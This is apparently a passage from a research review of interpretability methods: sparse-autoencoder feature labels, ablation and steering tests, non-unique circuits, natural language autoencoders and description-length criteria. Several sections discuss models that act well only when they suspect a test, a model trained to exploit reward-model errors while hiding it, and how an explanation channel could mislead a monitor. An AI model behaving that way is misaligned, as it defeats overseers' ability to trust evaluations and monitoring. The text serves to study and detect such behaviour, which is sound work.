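| Gemma-2 SAE, residual stream | 56.6 / 49.2 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 |
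| Gemma-2 SAE, MLP layers | 50.4 / 35.1 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 |
| Llama-3.1 SAE, residual stream | 30.3 / 71.8 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 |

For the Gemma-2 MLP features and the Llama neurons, labels from activating texts did barely better than guessing on the output test, even though the neuron labels passed the input test 85.6% of the time. On the Llama-3.1 SAE, though, labels from activating texts did as well as output-based labels on the output test.

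Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. They judged 41% of the pairs to be similar. In 23%, the labels described different but complementary aspects. In another 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in the remaining 13% the two had no clear relation.

The output test is not strict enough to distinguish similar labels. Both "lies" and "secrets" would probably pass a comparison with two random features, so two labels can tie on effects as well as on activations. To break such a tie, a researcher would need to steer the feature in situations where the labels predict different outputs, just as disagreement inputs separate labels that predict different activations.

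### Reading a feature's effects from the weights

It is possible to predict some of a feature's effects without running the model on any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare each feature with the model's own weights. Let $e_i$ be the list of weights that the encoder uses to detect feature $i$, $W_E$ the matrix that turns tokens into activations, and $W_U$ the matrix that turns the last activations into token scores. Then

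$$\text{input scores} = W_E\, e_i, \qquad \text{output scores} = W_U^{\top} d_i$$

give one number per token for what the feature responds to and one for what it promotes. (Liu and Deng normalise $d_i$ first.) One feature in Gemma-2-9B, for example, promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and similar words.

Liu and Deng flag a feature if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and a few tokens dominate the scores. Using output scores, they flagged an average of 24.0% of features per layer in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B. These percentages depend on an arbitrary cut-off, because they set each of the three thresholds so that half the features in one chosen layer would pass it. The pattern across layers is more informative. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of features with coherent output tokens rises from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last, while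 the share with coherent input tokens starts high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model. Labels based on output words would therefore miss most early features, and most late ones would be missed by labels based on input words.

Liu and Deng checked the predictions by ablation. For each of 100 flagged features per layer, they removed the feature and measured the change in the score of its top token. They compared this with the change from removing an unflagged feature of similar size that was active at the same position. The flagged feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for flagged features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. A change of 0.8 roughly doubles or halves a token's odds.

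Other features mainly affect the next attention layer. Some change which parts of the text a token's position attends to, and removing one of these changed attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature. A label may accurately describe the texts that activate such a feature, but neither that label nor a list of the words it promotes would show its effect on attention.

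For the invented feature, a list with "warning" and "verify" at the top would favour the label about caution. We couldn't choose between the labels if the list had no pattern, because the feature might act through attention.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

More than one explanation can get perfect results on causal tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check possible explanations exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

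An explanation of this network specifies an algorithm built from logic gates and the neurons that carry out each gate. Several algorithms compute XOR. One computes "a or b" and "not both a and b", then checks that both are true. Another computes "a but not b" and "b but not a", then checks whether either is true. The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so they can't both be correct accounts of what a particular set of neurons computes.

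Méloux and colleagues searched in both directions:

1. *Location first.* They took every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects inputs to the output, and ran it on its own. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. There were 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.
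2. *Algorithm first.* They took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps of each. To qualify, a match had to survive swaps like the one between Texas and California: when the researchers gave the neurons their values from another input, the output had to change exactly as the algorithm predicted, every time. After leaving out any match that another one contained, they had 159 "perfect minimal mappings". Both algorithms had some.

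Repeating the search on many networks showed that the number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the location-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had a single circuit with a single interpretation.

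Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three-neuron layers to compute up to six logic gates at once, expecting this to force the networks to use their neurons more efficiently. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but did not change significantly beyond that.

These toy networks are very different from a language model trained on a vast range of text. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so an explanation has to match very little. A language model must handle far more inputs and tasks, which could eliminate many rival explanations, but it also has vastly more neurons in which to find them. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to larger models, but argue that anyone who thinks it disappears should show why.

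They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, it can continue through any of these 3,209, so the whole network has at least that many. The result shows that the problem can occur with more realistic data, but it is weaker evidence about larger networks because the layers they searched were only three neurons wide.

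The circuits are also less varied than the counts suggest. Adding a nearly irrelevant neuron to a perfect circuit can produce another perfect circuit, so many of the 85 may be near-duplicates. That doesn't account for the algorithm-first result, where two different algorithms both passed a strict causal test in the same network.

### Alternative neurons in real language models

Researchers cannot test every possible circuit in a full language model, but finding two good circuits is enough to show that neither is unique. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if the model performs a task almost as well after researchers remove everything else. Circuits for a task are non-unique if two different ones are faithful, and strongly non-unique if those two share few connections. This applies the idea of a tied set to circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*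 (Yavuz, 2026) reports that *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews further evidence, including parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B that write the same answer token at the same time.

Yavuz's own experiments test all combinations within a small group of neurons, using two-step questions like the one about Dallas. For example, the model has to say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The main character is Simba, and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, giving the neurons in each subset the values they have when the question asks only for the main character. In this example, the answer counted as changed if "Simba" became more likely than "Scar".

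| Model | Questions on which the 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Changing the activations of 12 random neurons never altered an answer. On the *Lion King* question, as few as four neurons were enough in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama, so a report that "these 12 neurons" produce the answer would have named more neurons than necessary. On 17 of the 28 questions, a completely separate subset would also have worked.

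Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence as the difference between the token scores of the right answer and the alternative answer. When this margin was below 4, non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of 15 questions, compared with 4 of 13 when it was 4 or more. Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at the Qwen results, and so describes this analysis as exploratory.

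Much of the pattern may arise because the neurons' effects are roughly additive. Suppose that all 12 together lower the margin by 6. If the margin is 2, two subsets with no neurons in common could each lower it by more than 2 and so change the answer. If the margin is 5, two such subsets would need a combined effect of more than 10, so any two subsets that change the answer must share neurons. A group of neurons can therefore look unique just because the answer was hard to change. Yavuz also searched only within the chosen 12, so there may be alternatives elsewhere in the model even for the confident answers.

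In a separate experiment, two methods of ablation gave different results for the same neurons. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin between the options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also had a similar effect on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their values with values from other capital questions, the margin hardly moved, even though the zeroing results would normally count as good evidence that these neurons matter for knowledge of capitals.

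The neurons had almost the same activation on every question. The model depends on that constant signal, so setting it to zero disrupts the answer, but there is no evidence that the signal contains anything about Paris or Stockholm. A label such as "capital cities" would have passed the zero-ablation test without being right. This error is less likely with SAE features, which are inactive on most texts, so zero is a normal value for them. But steering them to extreme values can also take the model outside its normal range.

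The *Lion King* experiment also involved some disruption, since values from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the margin. Yavuz therefore does not claim that the neurons represent only the intermediate answer. The study covers only small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and at most 11 two-step questions per model.

### What an intervention can rule out

Suppose the invented feature is active on a fraudulent invoice and the model warns the user. A researcher sets the feature to its value on a matching honest invoice, and the warning disappears. Equally large changes to random features leave the warning in place. If repeated trials give the same result, the feature is not a by-product that later layers ignore, and a label describing it as having no effect on caution is wrong, at least for invoices like this one.

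The result leaves open how the edit worked. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, from work by Makelov and colleagues, in which an edit changes the answer through a route that the model does not normally use. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular directions of length one. The activation along $u$ tracks a concept, but later layers ignore it. The activation along $v$ would affect the output, but it is normally dormant. Now suppose that a researcher patches along the combined direction $d = (u + v)/\sqrt{2}$, using a text on which the activation along $u$ is higher by $\delta$. The edit adds

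$$(\delta u \cdot d)\, d = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\, d = \frac{\delta}{2}\,(u + v)$$

Half of the difference in the concept now appears along $v$, and the output changes, even though the model never uses $v$ for this concept on its own. For the same reason, if a researcher steers a "deception" feature and the model lies more, the result shows that this direction can produce lies but doesn't establish that the model relies on it when it lies without steering.

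An edit that changes nothing is harder to interpret. If the warning remains after ablation, the model may not use the feature, or it may have a second feature that has the same effect. If either feature is enough to produce the warning, removing one at a time will suggest that neither matters, and the warning will disappear only when both are removed. A null result therefore shows that the feature wasn't necessary for this warning, but the feature may still have contributed to it.

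Interventions also need an input on which the model shows the behaviour being studied. The "hidden goal" and "deceptive role" labels may predict the same effects for every edit made during a scripted lie, so without a confirmed case of hidden deception, changing activations can't distinguish them any better than reading activations can.

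## Free-text explanations scored by rebuilding the activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's whole activation at a single token in a few lines of ordinary English, whereas a feature label describes one feature across many texts. An NLA's description might be that the model plans to end a line of verse with "rabbit", or that it suspects it is being tested. Nobody has a list of correct descriptions, so researchers score each one by how accurately a second network can rebuild the activation from the text alone. As with feature labels, incompatible descriptions can score equally well.

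### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA has two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. Training repeats four steps:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of one word in a fixed prompt, and writes an explanation $z$ of four or five snippets.
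2. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from, reads $z$ and produces an estimate $\hat{h}$.
3. Ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor to bring $\hat{h}$ closer to $h$.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the verbaliser to favour explanations that led to small errors.

The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

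where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Neither training goal requires readable English. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training for both parts. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets that break off at random points and describes what a language model might be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. This warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the verbaliser's wording close to what it was after the warm start. The explanations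 are readable because of the warm start and the penalty, so their fluency is not evidence that they are true.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can be sufficient for finding an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

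They imagine an explanation with two clauses. The first is that the state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be all that the reconstructor needs. In that case, deleting the second clause leaves the score unchanged, and so may replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the second clause does affect the reconstruction, it earns credit for moving $\hat{h}$ closer to $h$, whether or not it is true. When both vectors have length one, the error is

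$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so any two texts that lead to the same angle tie. An intervention could separate the three versions, because only the first predicts that changing the state will change how the model delivers bad news.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this point. Let $V$ be the verbaliser and $R$ the reconstructor, and let $\sigma$ be a one-to-one rewriting of texts that, for example, swaps the two accounts of the model's purpose wherever they occur. Apply $\sigma$ to everything the verbaliser writes, and undo it before the reconstructor reads the text:

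$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

The reconstructions are unchanged, but a human reader now gets the wrong explanation. So even a perfect reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true as a person would read it.

The proof shows what is possible, but the NLAs that training produces could still be mostly truthful. They don't seem to rely heavily on a private code, because FVE fell only slightly when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled them and translated them into French.

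The score can also fail to reward true information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations of length one, pointing up, down, left and right. A text that correctly narrows these down to left and right halves the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, so the expected error of the reconstructor's best single guess stays at 2.

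### What the score rewards in practice

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how individual claims affect the score. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, and a smaller Claude model split the explanations into claims about that text and judged each one. They then deleted claims one at a time and measured the added reconstruction error. Deleting true claims added more error than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text added more error than deleting unrelated false ones, though both trends were noisy. One related false claim, about a text on Korean historical records, named a Korean chronicle that the text never mentioned.

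Šekrst and Geld take this ordering as evidence that the score measures closeness, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest. The result also fits a score that gives partial credit for being partly right, since a claim about the wrong Korean chronicle is less wrong than one about football. A more serious limitation is that all the deleted claims were about the input text. No claims about what the model was doing were deleted or falsified, so the experiment doesn't directly test the "sorry" example.

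Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, came closer to testing whether false text can score well. They trained two NLAs on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one with the usual warm start and one warm-started on deliberately false summaries written by Claude. The first reached a final FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68, although a judge found 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. The false summaries still quoted the last word of each snippet correctly, which may explain much of the result. Another NLA, warm-started on only the last paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the final token, reached 0.67.

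Training should gradually remove false claims if they hurt reconstruction, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Šekrst and Geld conclude that there is no real pressure towards accuracy. The trend was worse on open models. The share of plausible claims in Zhang and Turner's normal NLA fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. In the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

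Lek and colleagues also found that, during the same training, the explanations increasingly helped a judge answer questions that required telling similar texts apart, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Text can therefore carry more information about an activation while containing more false statements.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much the score depends on specific details. Dingeto replaced a detail in each of 1,517 claims from a released NLA with a false alternative, and the reconstruction got clearly worse for only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that is present. But paraphrasing did little harm to the reconstruction, while masking the content words made it much worse, so the general subject of the text seems to account for most of the score.

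Denamganaï's experiments separate identification from description more directly. A monitor reads an explanation and tries to pick the true account of a conversation from a list. In one version, the wrong answers describe other conversations. In the other, they describe the same conversation with one or two facts changed. Denamganaï scores each monitor by how much of the possible improvement it achieves over a monitor that reads an explanation of some other conversation. For Qwen, monitors scored 58% to 74% when they only had to find the right conversation. When they had to reject altered facts, a language model reading the explanation scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same language model scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

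Changes to training can reduce false claims. Lek and colleagues' Flow-NLA rewards explanations for helping a network recover activations from noisy versions of them, which gives credit for information that a single best guess ignores. On Gemma-3-12B, it lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61% with little change in usefulness. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final phase in which a judge rewards true claims and penalises false ones. Accuracy rose substantially, although longer use of this reward made the explanations vague. But the judge can only check claims against the text, so it would not penalise a false account of the model's motives.

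### Editing the explanation to change behaviour

Stronger evidence for NLAs comes from experiments that change what the model does. Let $z$ be an explanation and $z'$ an edited version. The reconstructor turns both into activations, and the researchers add the difference to the model's real activation, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

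In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanation of the activation at the line break suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They then steered the model with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original explanations. The model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

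Since the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", the edit may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation, and odd answers became more common than after steering with a random vector. The edit mentioned neither odd numbers nor any particular answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured a belief that comes before the choice of number. (The behaviour itself was fragile and did not seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public interface.)

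Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt that penalised even numbers. The result would then show that the edited state affects the choice of number, but not whether that state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The edits also test the reconstructor better than the verbaliser, because they show that the reconstructor can turn "penalized" into a direction with a suitable effect. A useful control would add the same vector at a token where the explanation doesn't mention rewards. If the answers changed just as much, the effect would be weak evidence for the original explanation.

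Šekrst and Geld suggest making such edits a routine check. If changing a claim about the model's purpose doesn't change the reconstruction, the score gives that claim no support. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the claim predicts.

### A belief about being tested, or an artificial-looking prompt

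The dispute matters most for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is undergoing a test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass every safety evaluation, and it might never mention its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and had a grader look for signs of this awareness in the NLA's explanations. One positive explanation was enough to flag a transcript. They could not observe the model's true belief, so they changed conditions that should affect it:

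- *Tests and real use.* The flagged share exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these 10, the model never voiced any suspicion. The flagged share of real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was 4%.
- *Steering.* Adding a direction associated with being tested raised the flagged share on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the share.
- *Realism.* Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary use. A formal multiple-choice question about a chemical compound became a chatty request from someone in a lab. The flagged share was equal or lower each time, though several of the differences were within the noise.

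Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they point out that a state representing only the artificial look of a prompt, or the layout of a benchmark, would change in the same way. This explains the realism result as well as a belief does. The explanation seems less convincing for the steering result, because the researchers derived the steering direction from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, paired with a matched control. A representation of testing as a topic could still explain that result, and the data hints at one, since both of the flagged Claude Code sessions were conversations about designing evaluations.

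The grader's standard is also consistent with the weaker reading. The grader counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions), but a person can recognise the style of an exam question without believing that anyone is examining them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a stricter scheme for grading a model's written reasoning. It distinguishes between the belief that a question comes from a test-like source and the belief that someone is evaluating the model, and it does not count either belief as present merely because a prompt seems artificial.

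Studies of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, suggest that the concern is realistic. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that probes for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.1-8B may be responding to benchmark layout. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work by Devbunova in which training on pairs that separated format from context did recover a real signal of context. The same idea gives disagreement inputs for NLAs:

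| Input | Belief about being tested | Artificial look |
|---|---|---|
| Exam question in benchmark layout | high | high |
| The same question as a casual message | low | low |
| Convincingly real request in benchmark layout | low | high |
| Casual message with a credible sign that it is a test | high | low |

The published comparisons resemble the first two rows, where the readings agree. The last two rows would distinguish between the readings, but only with a control in which the same sign of a test refers to somebody else's test. Without that control, the topic of testing alone could produce the result.

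If an NLA's explanations don't mention awareness, that is weak evidence that the model has none. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the explanations mentioned suspicion less often than the model's own words did. Even explanations of tokens right next to the model's stated suspicion did not mention it.

### Where other means of checking exist

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using explanations as a source of hypotheses and confirming these by other means, rather than treating reconstruction as proof. They also advise reading explanations for themes that recur across tokens. In their data, claims about themes were more accurate than claims about details, and recurring claims were more likely to be true.

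Repetition could also come from the verbaliser's habits. Zhang and Turner tested this by adding "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary. Training removed the sentence from all explanations within 100 steps, presumably because it used up space without helping reconstruction. This suggests that training removes habits unrelated to the activation, but a habit of writing "evaluation" whenever a prompt looks like an exam could survive because it would help reconstruction.

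Some hypotheses are easy to confirm. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations suggested that the model had represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. The researchers looked for a cause and found training examples with translated prompts but untranslated answers. In another case, the model ignored a calculator that the researchers had rigged to give a wrong result. The explanations suggested that the model was relying on an answer it had computed earlier, and a separate analysis of its features supported this.

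Researchers can also test explanations on a model whose motive they already know because they trained it in. In an auditing game, a language-model agent investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed errors in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with an NLA identified this root cause without access to the training data, whereas SAEs did not reliably help. The NLA explanations sometimes mentioned "known reward model biases", which correctly explained the model's odd behavior in addition to helping identify an activation. NLAs can therefore describe motives correctly, but success depended on the layer, since NLAs trained on a later one did not mention reward models. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of individual quirks that agents found.

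Newer work also checks descriptions against known facts, whether planted or recorded. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues studied models trained to conceal a secret word in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's, and descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B could usually identify a writer's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the writer's own text.

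A claim about why a model gave an answer can sometimes be checked by running the model again. For example, removing a hint from a prompt shows whether the hint caused the answer. NLAs have done poorly on this kind of test. In Denamganaï's experiments, a linear probe could detect the hint's influence from the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on a similar test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps. They suggest that activations may contain little about what a model would have done otherwise, but Denamganaï's probe results are evidence against this, at least for the models in that study. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) predicted whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Predictions from transcripts alone scored 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, and adding clues from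 NLA explanations raised the score by 0.001.

No comparable check exists for a deployed model's belief that it is being tested, or for a hidden goal that nobody planted. Researchers can easily remove a hint and compare the two runs, but they can't do the same with a goal they haven't located. Šekrst and Geld therefore say that the advice to confirm by other means "is sound exactly where it is least needed". Disagreement inputs can still rule out particular rival explanations, such as the layout of a prompt, even when they can't confirm the belief.

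## Choosing an explanation when tests do not decide

When two labels do equally well on the available tests, a researcher can report both or choose one using a criterion other than fit. The most familiar criterion is simplicity.

### The shortest message

Minimum description length (MDL) turns the preference for simple explanations into a calculation. Imagine that a sender wants to tell a receiver on which of the 1,000 snippets the invented feature is active. Both have the snippets and the same judge. The sender transmits a label, the receiver runs the judge with it, and the sender then lists the snippets that the judge got wrong. The best label is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

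$$\text{total length} = \text{bits for the label} + \text{bits for the errors}$$

If the judge is wrong on a share $p$ of $n$ snippets, listing the errors takes about $nH(p)$ bits, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The table assumes a price of 10 bits per word.

| Label | Bits for the label | Errors | Bits for the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: someone is deceiving another person | 50 | 140 | 584 | 634 |
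| B: a character in a story or game hides the truth | 100 | 142 | 589 | 689 |
| C: talk of secrets | 30 | 150 | 610 | 640 |
| D: conversation between people | 30 | 300 | 881 | 911 |

A wins by 55 bits, but 50 of them come from B's label being five words longer. Rewording B as "lies in fiction" would lower its total to 619 if the judge's answers stayed the same, and B would win. Shortening A to "deception" would then lower A's total to 594 and put A ahead again. In MDL, a message one bit shorter corresponds to a hypothesis twice as probable, so the original 55 bits would amount to odds of more than $10^{16}$ to 1, which a difference of five words does not justify.

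The calculation is more useful against labels that keep adding clauses. An extra three-word clause adds 30 bits, and each error it removes subtracts about 2.6 bits, so it has to remove about 12 errors to offset its length. This discourages descriptions such as "lies, or secrets, or card games" that fit the snippets by listing their topics.

### Description length for a whole dictionary

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply MDL one step earlier, to the SAE's dictionary instead of the labels. The message now consists of the feature activations, plus a decoder that the sender transmits only once. For a token with $L_0$ active features from a dictionary of $D$, and $B$ bits for each activation's strength, it takes at most about

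$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. A typical SAE for GPT-2 has 65 active features out of 25,000, which gives 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per strength. Sending the 768 original activations would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would ever be active, but naming it would take about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies by the 7 bits instead of adding them. The SAE still has the shortest message.) The comparison flatters the SAE somewhat, since it recovers only 93% of the variance and the other two lose nothing.

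Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs of different sizes on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. The features of sparser SAEs looked like whole digits, and those of denser SAEs looked like small fragments.

Sparsity and description length can favor different choices about whether to split a feature. Suppose two concepts each occur on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. A dictionary can give each concept a feature, or it can have three features, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The three-feature version is always sparser, and here it averages 0.19 active features per token, against 0.20 for the two-feature version. But specifying which features are active takes 0.95 bits per token with three features, against 0.94 with two. If the concepts instead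 occur together on 9% of tokens, the three-feature version takes only 0.60 bits and is better on both measures.

Explanation A fits if the dictionary has separate features for "deception" and "fiction", while B fits if it has split off a feature for "deception in fiction". Ordinary SAE training rewards sparsity, which favours splitting features as far as the size of the dictionary allows. This gives some reason to expect narrow features like the one B describes, even though A is the shorter label.

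Description length can also decide between two ways of rebuilding the same activation, such as "conversation plus deception" and "a lot of conversation plus deception without conversation". *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* (Ayonrinde, 2024) proposes choosing the version whose activation strengths are more usual for the features involved, because common values take fewer bits to send. Ayonrinde found a real case in an SAE for Gemma 2, where one version described the activation purely in terms of symbols and the other mentioned expressions of inability. But the strengths in the two versions differed by only about 1%, so they would hardly affect the description length. Ayonrinde presents this method as one possible solution and expects the problem to matter little in practice to most SAE users.

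Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can decide between explanations. In their exhaustive search of small XOR networks, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. They ask whether one extra node is reason enough to dismiss an entirely different account of a network. MDL would add only a few bits for that node, which is a reason to slightly prefer the smaller account but a poor reason to rule out the other.

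### Simple in which vocabulary?

The length of a label also depends on which words a language has. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". An emerald is grue if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well but imply different colors for emeralds first examined in 2050 or later.

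Whether "green" or "grue" seems simpler depends on which words are basic. "Grue" seems more complicated to us because its definition mentions a date. But people whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue if someone examines it before 2050, and otherwise green) would have to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before 2050, and otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem more complicated to them.

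Labels have the same problem. In a language with the word "sham" for deception in fiction and "scam" for deception outside it, B would be "sham" and A would be "sham or scam". B would then have the shorter label, although the network had not changed. An explanation should match the distinctions the network makes, and the length of an English phrase is only indirect evidence of those. Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have already used in many successful predictions. There is some reason to do this for language models, since they learn from human text and may well pick up the categories that human words describe. The reason is weaker for a feature that an SAE has produced by decomposing the activations.

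Counting bits in an SAE's dictionary has the same difficulty, because the SAE's design helps determine the dictionary and therefore which explanations count as short. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* explains that each SAE design assumes concepts are organised in a particular way, and that the SAE works well only if the data match that assumption.

### Prior odds

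Background knowledge about the model can make one explanation more likely than another before testing. By Bayes' theorem, test results multiply these prior odds. In a tie, the multiplier is close to 1, so the test barely changes the odds.

Suppose one auditor searches the SAE's training text and finds many fraudulent emails and false reports. This auditor thinks a general deception feature is likely, because the SAE had many lies outside fiction to learn from, and gives A odds of 4 to 1. A second auditor notices that the dictionary already has a separate feature for fraud. That suggests the SAE has split deception into narrower features, so this auditor gives B odds of 4 to 1. A tied test leaves both sets of odds unchanged, so the first auditor still gives A a probability of 80% and the second gives it 20%.

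The auditors could reduce their disagreement by sharing their observations. If both started from even odds and each accepts the other's observation as independent evidence, the two factors of 4 cancel and both return to 50%. New tests would help more. Under the earlier assumption that the right label matches on 85% of disagreement inputs, a lead of three matches for A multiplies each auditor's odds by 182. Even if they hadn't shared their observations, this would put the first auditor at 99.9% and the second at 98%. But for the "hidden goal" and "deceptive role" labels, nobody can produce the inputs needed to resolve the disagreement.

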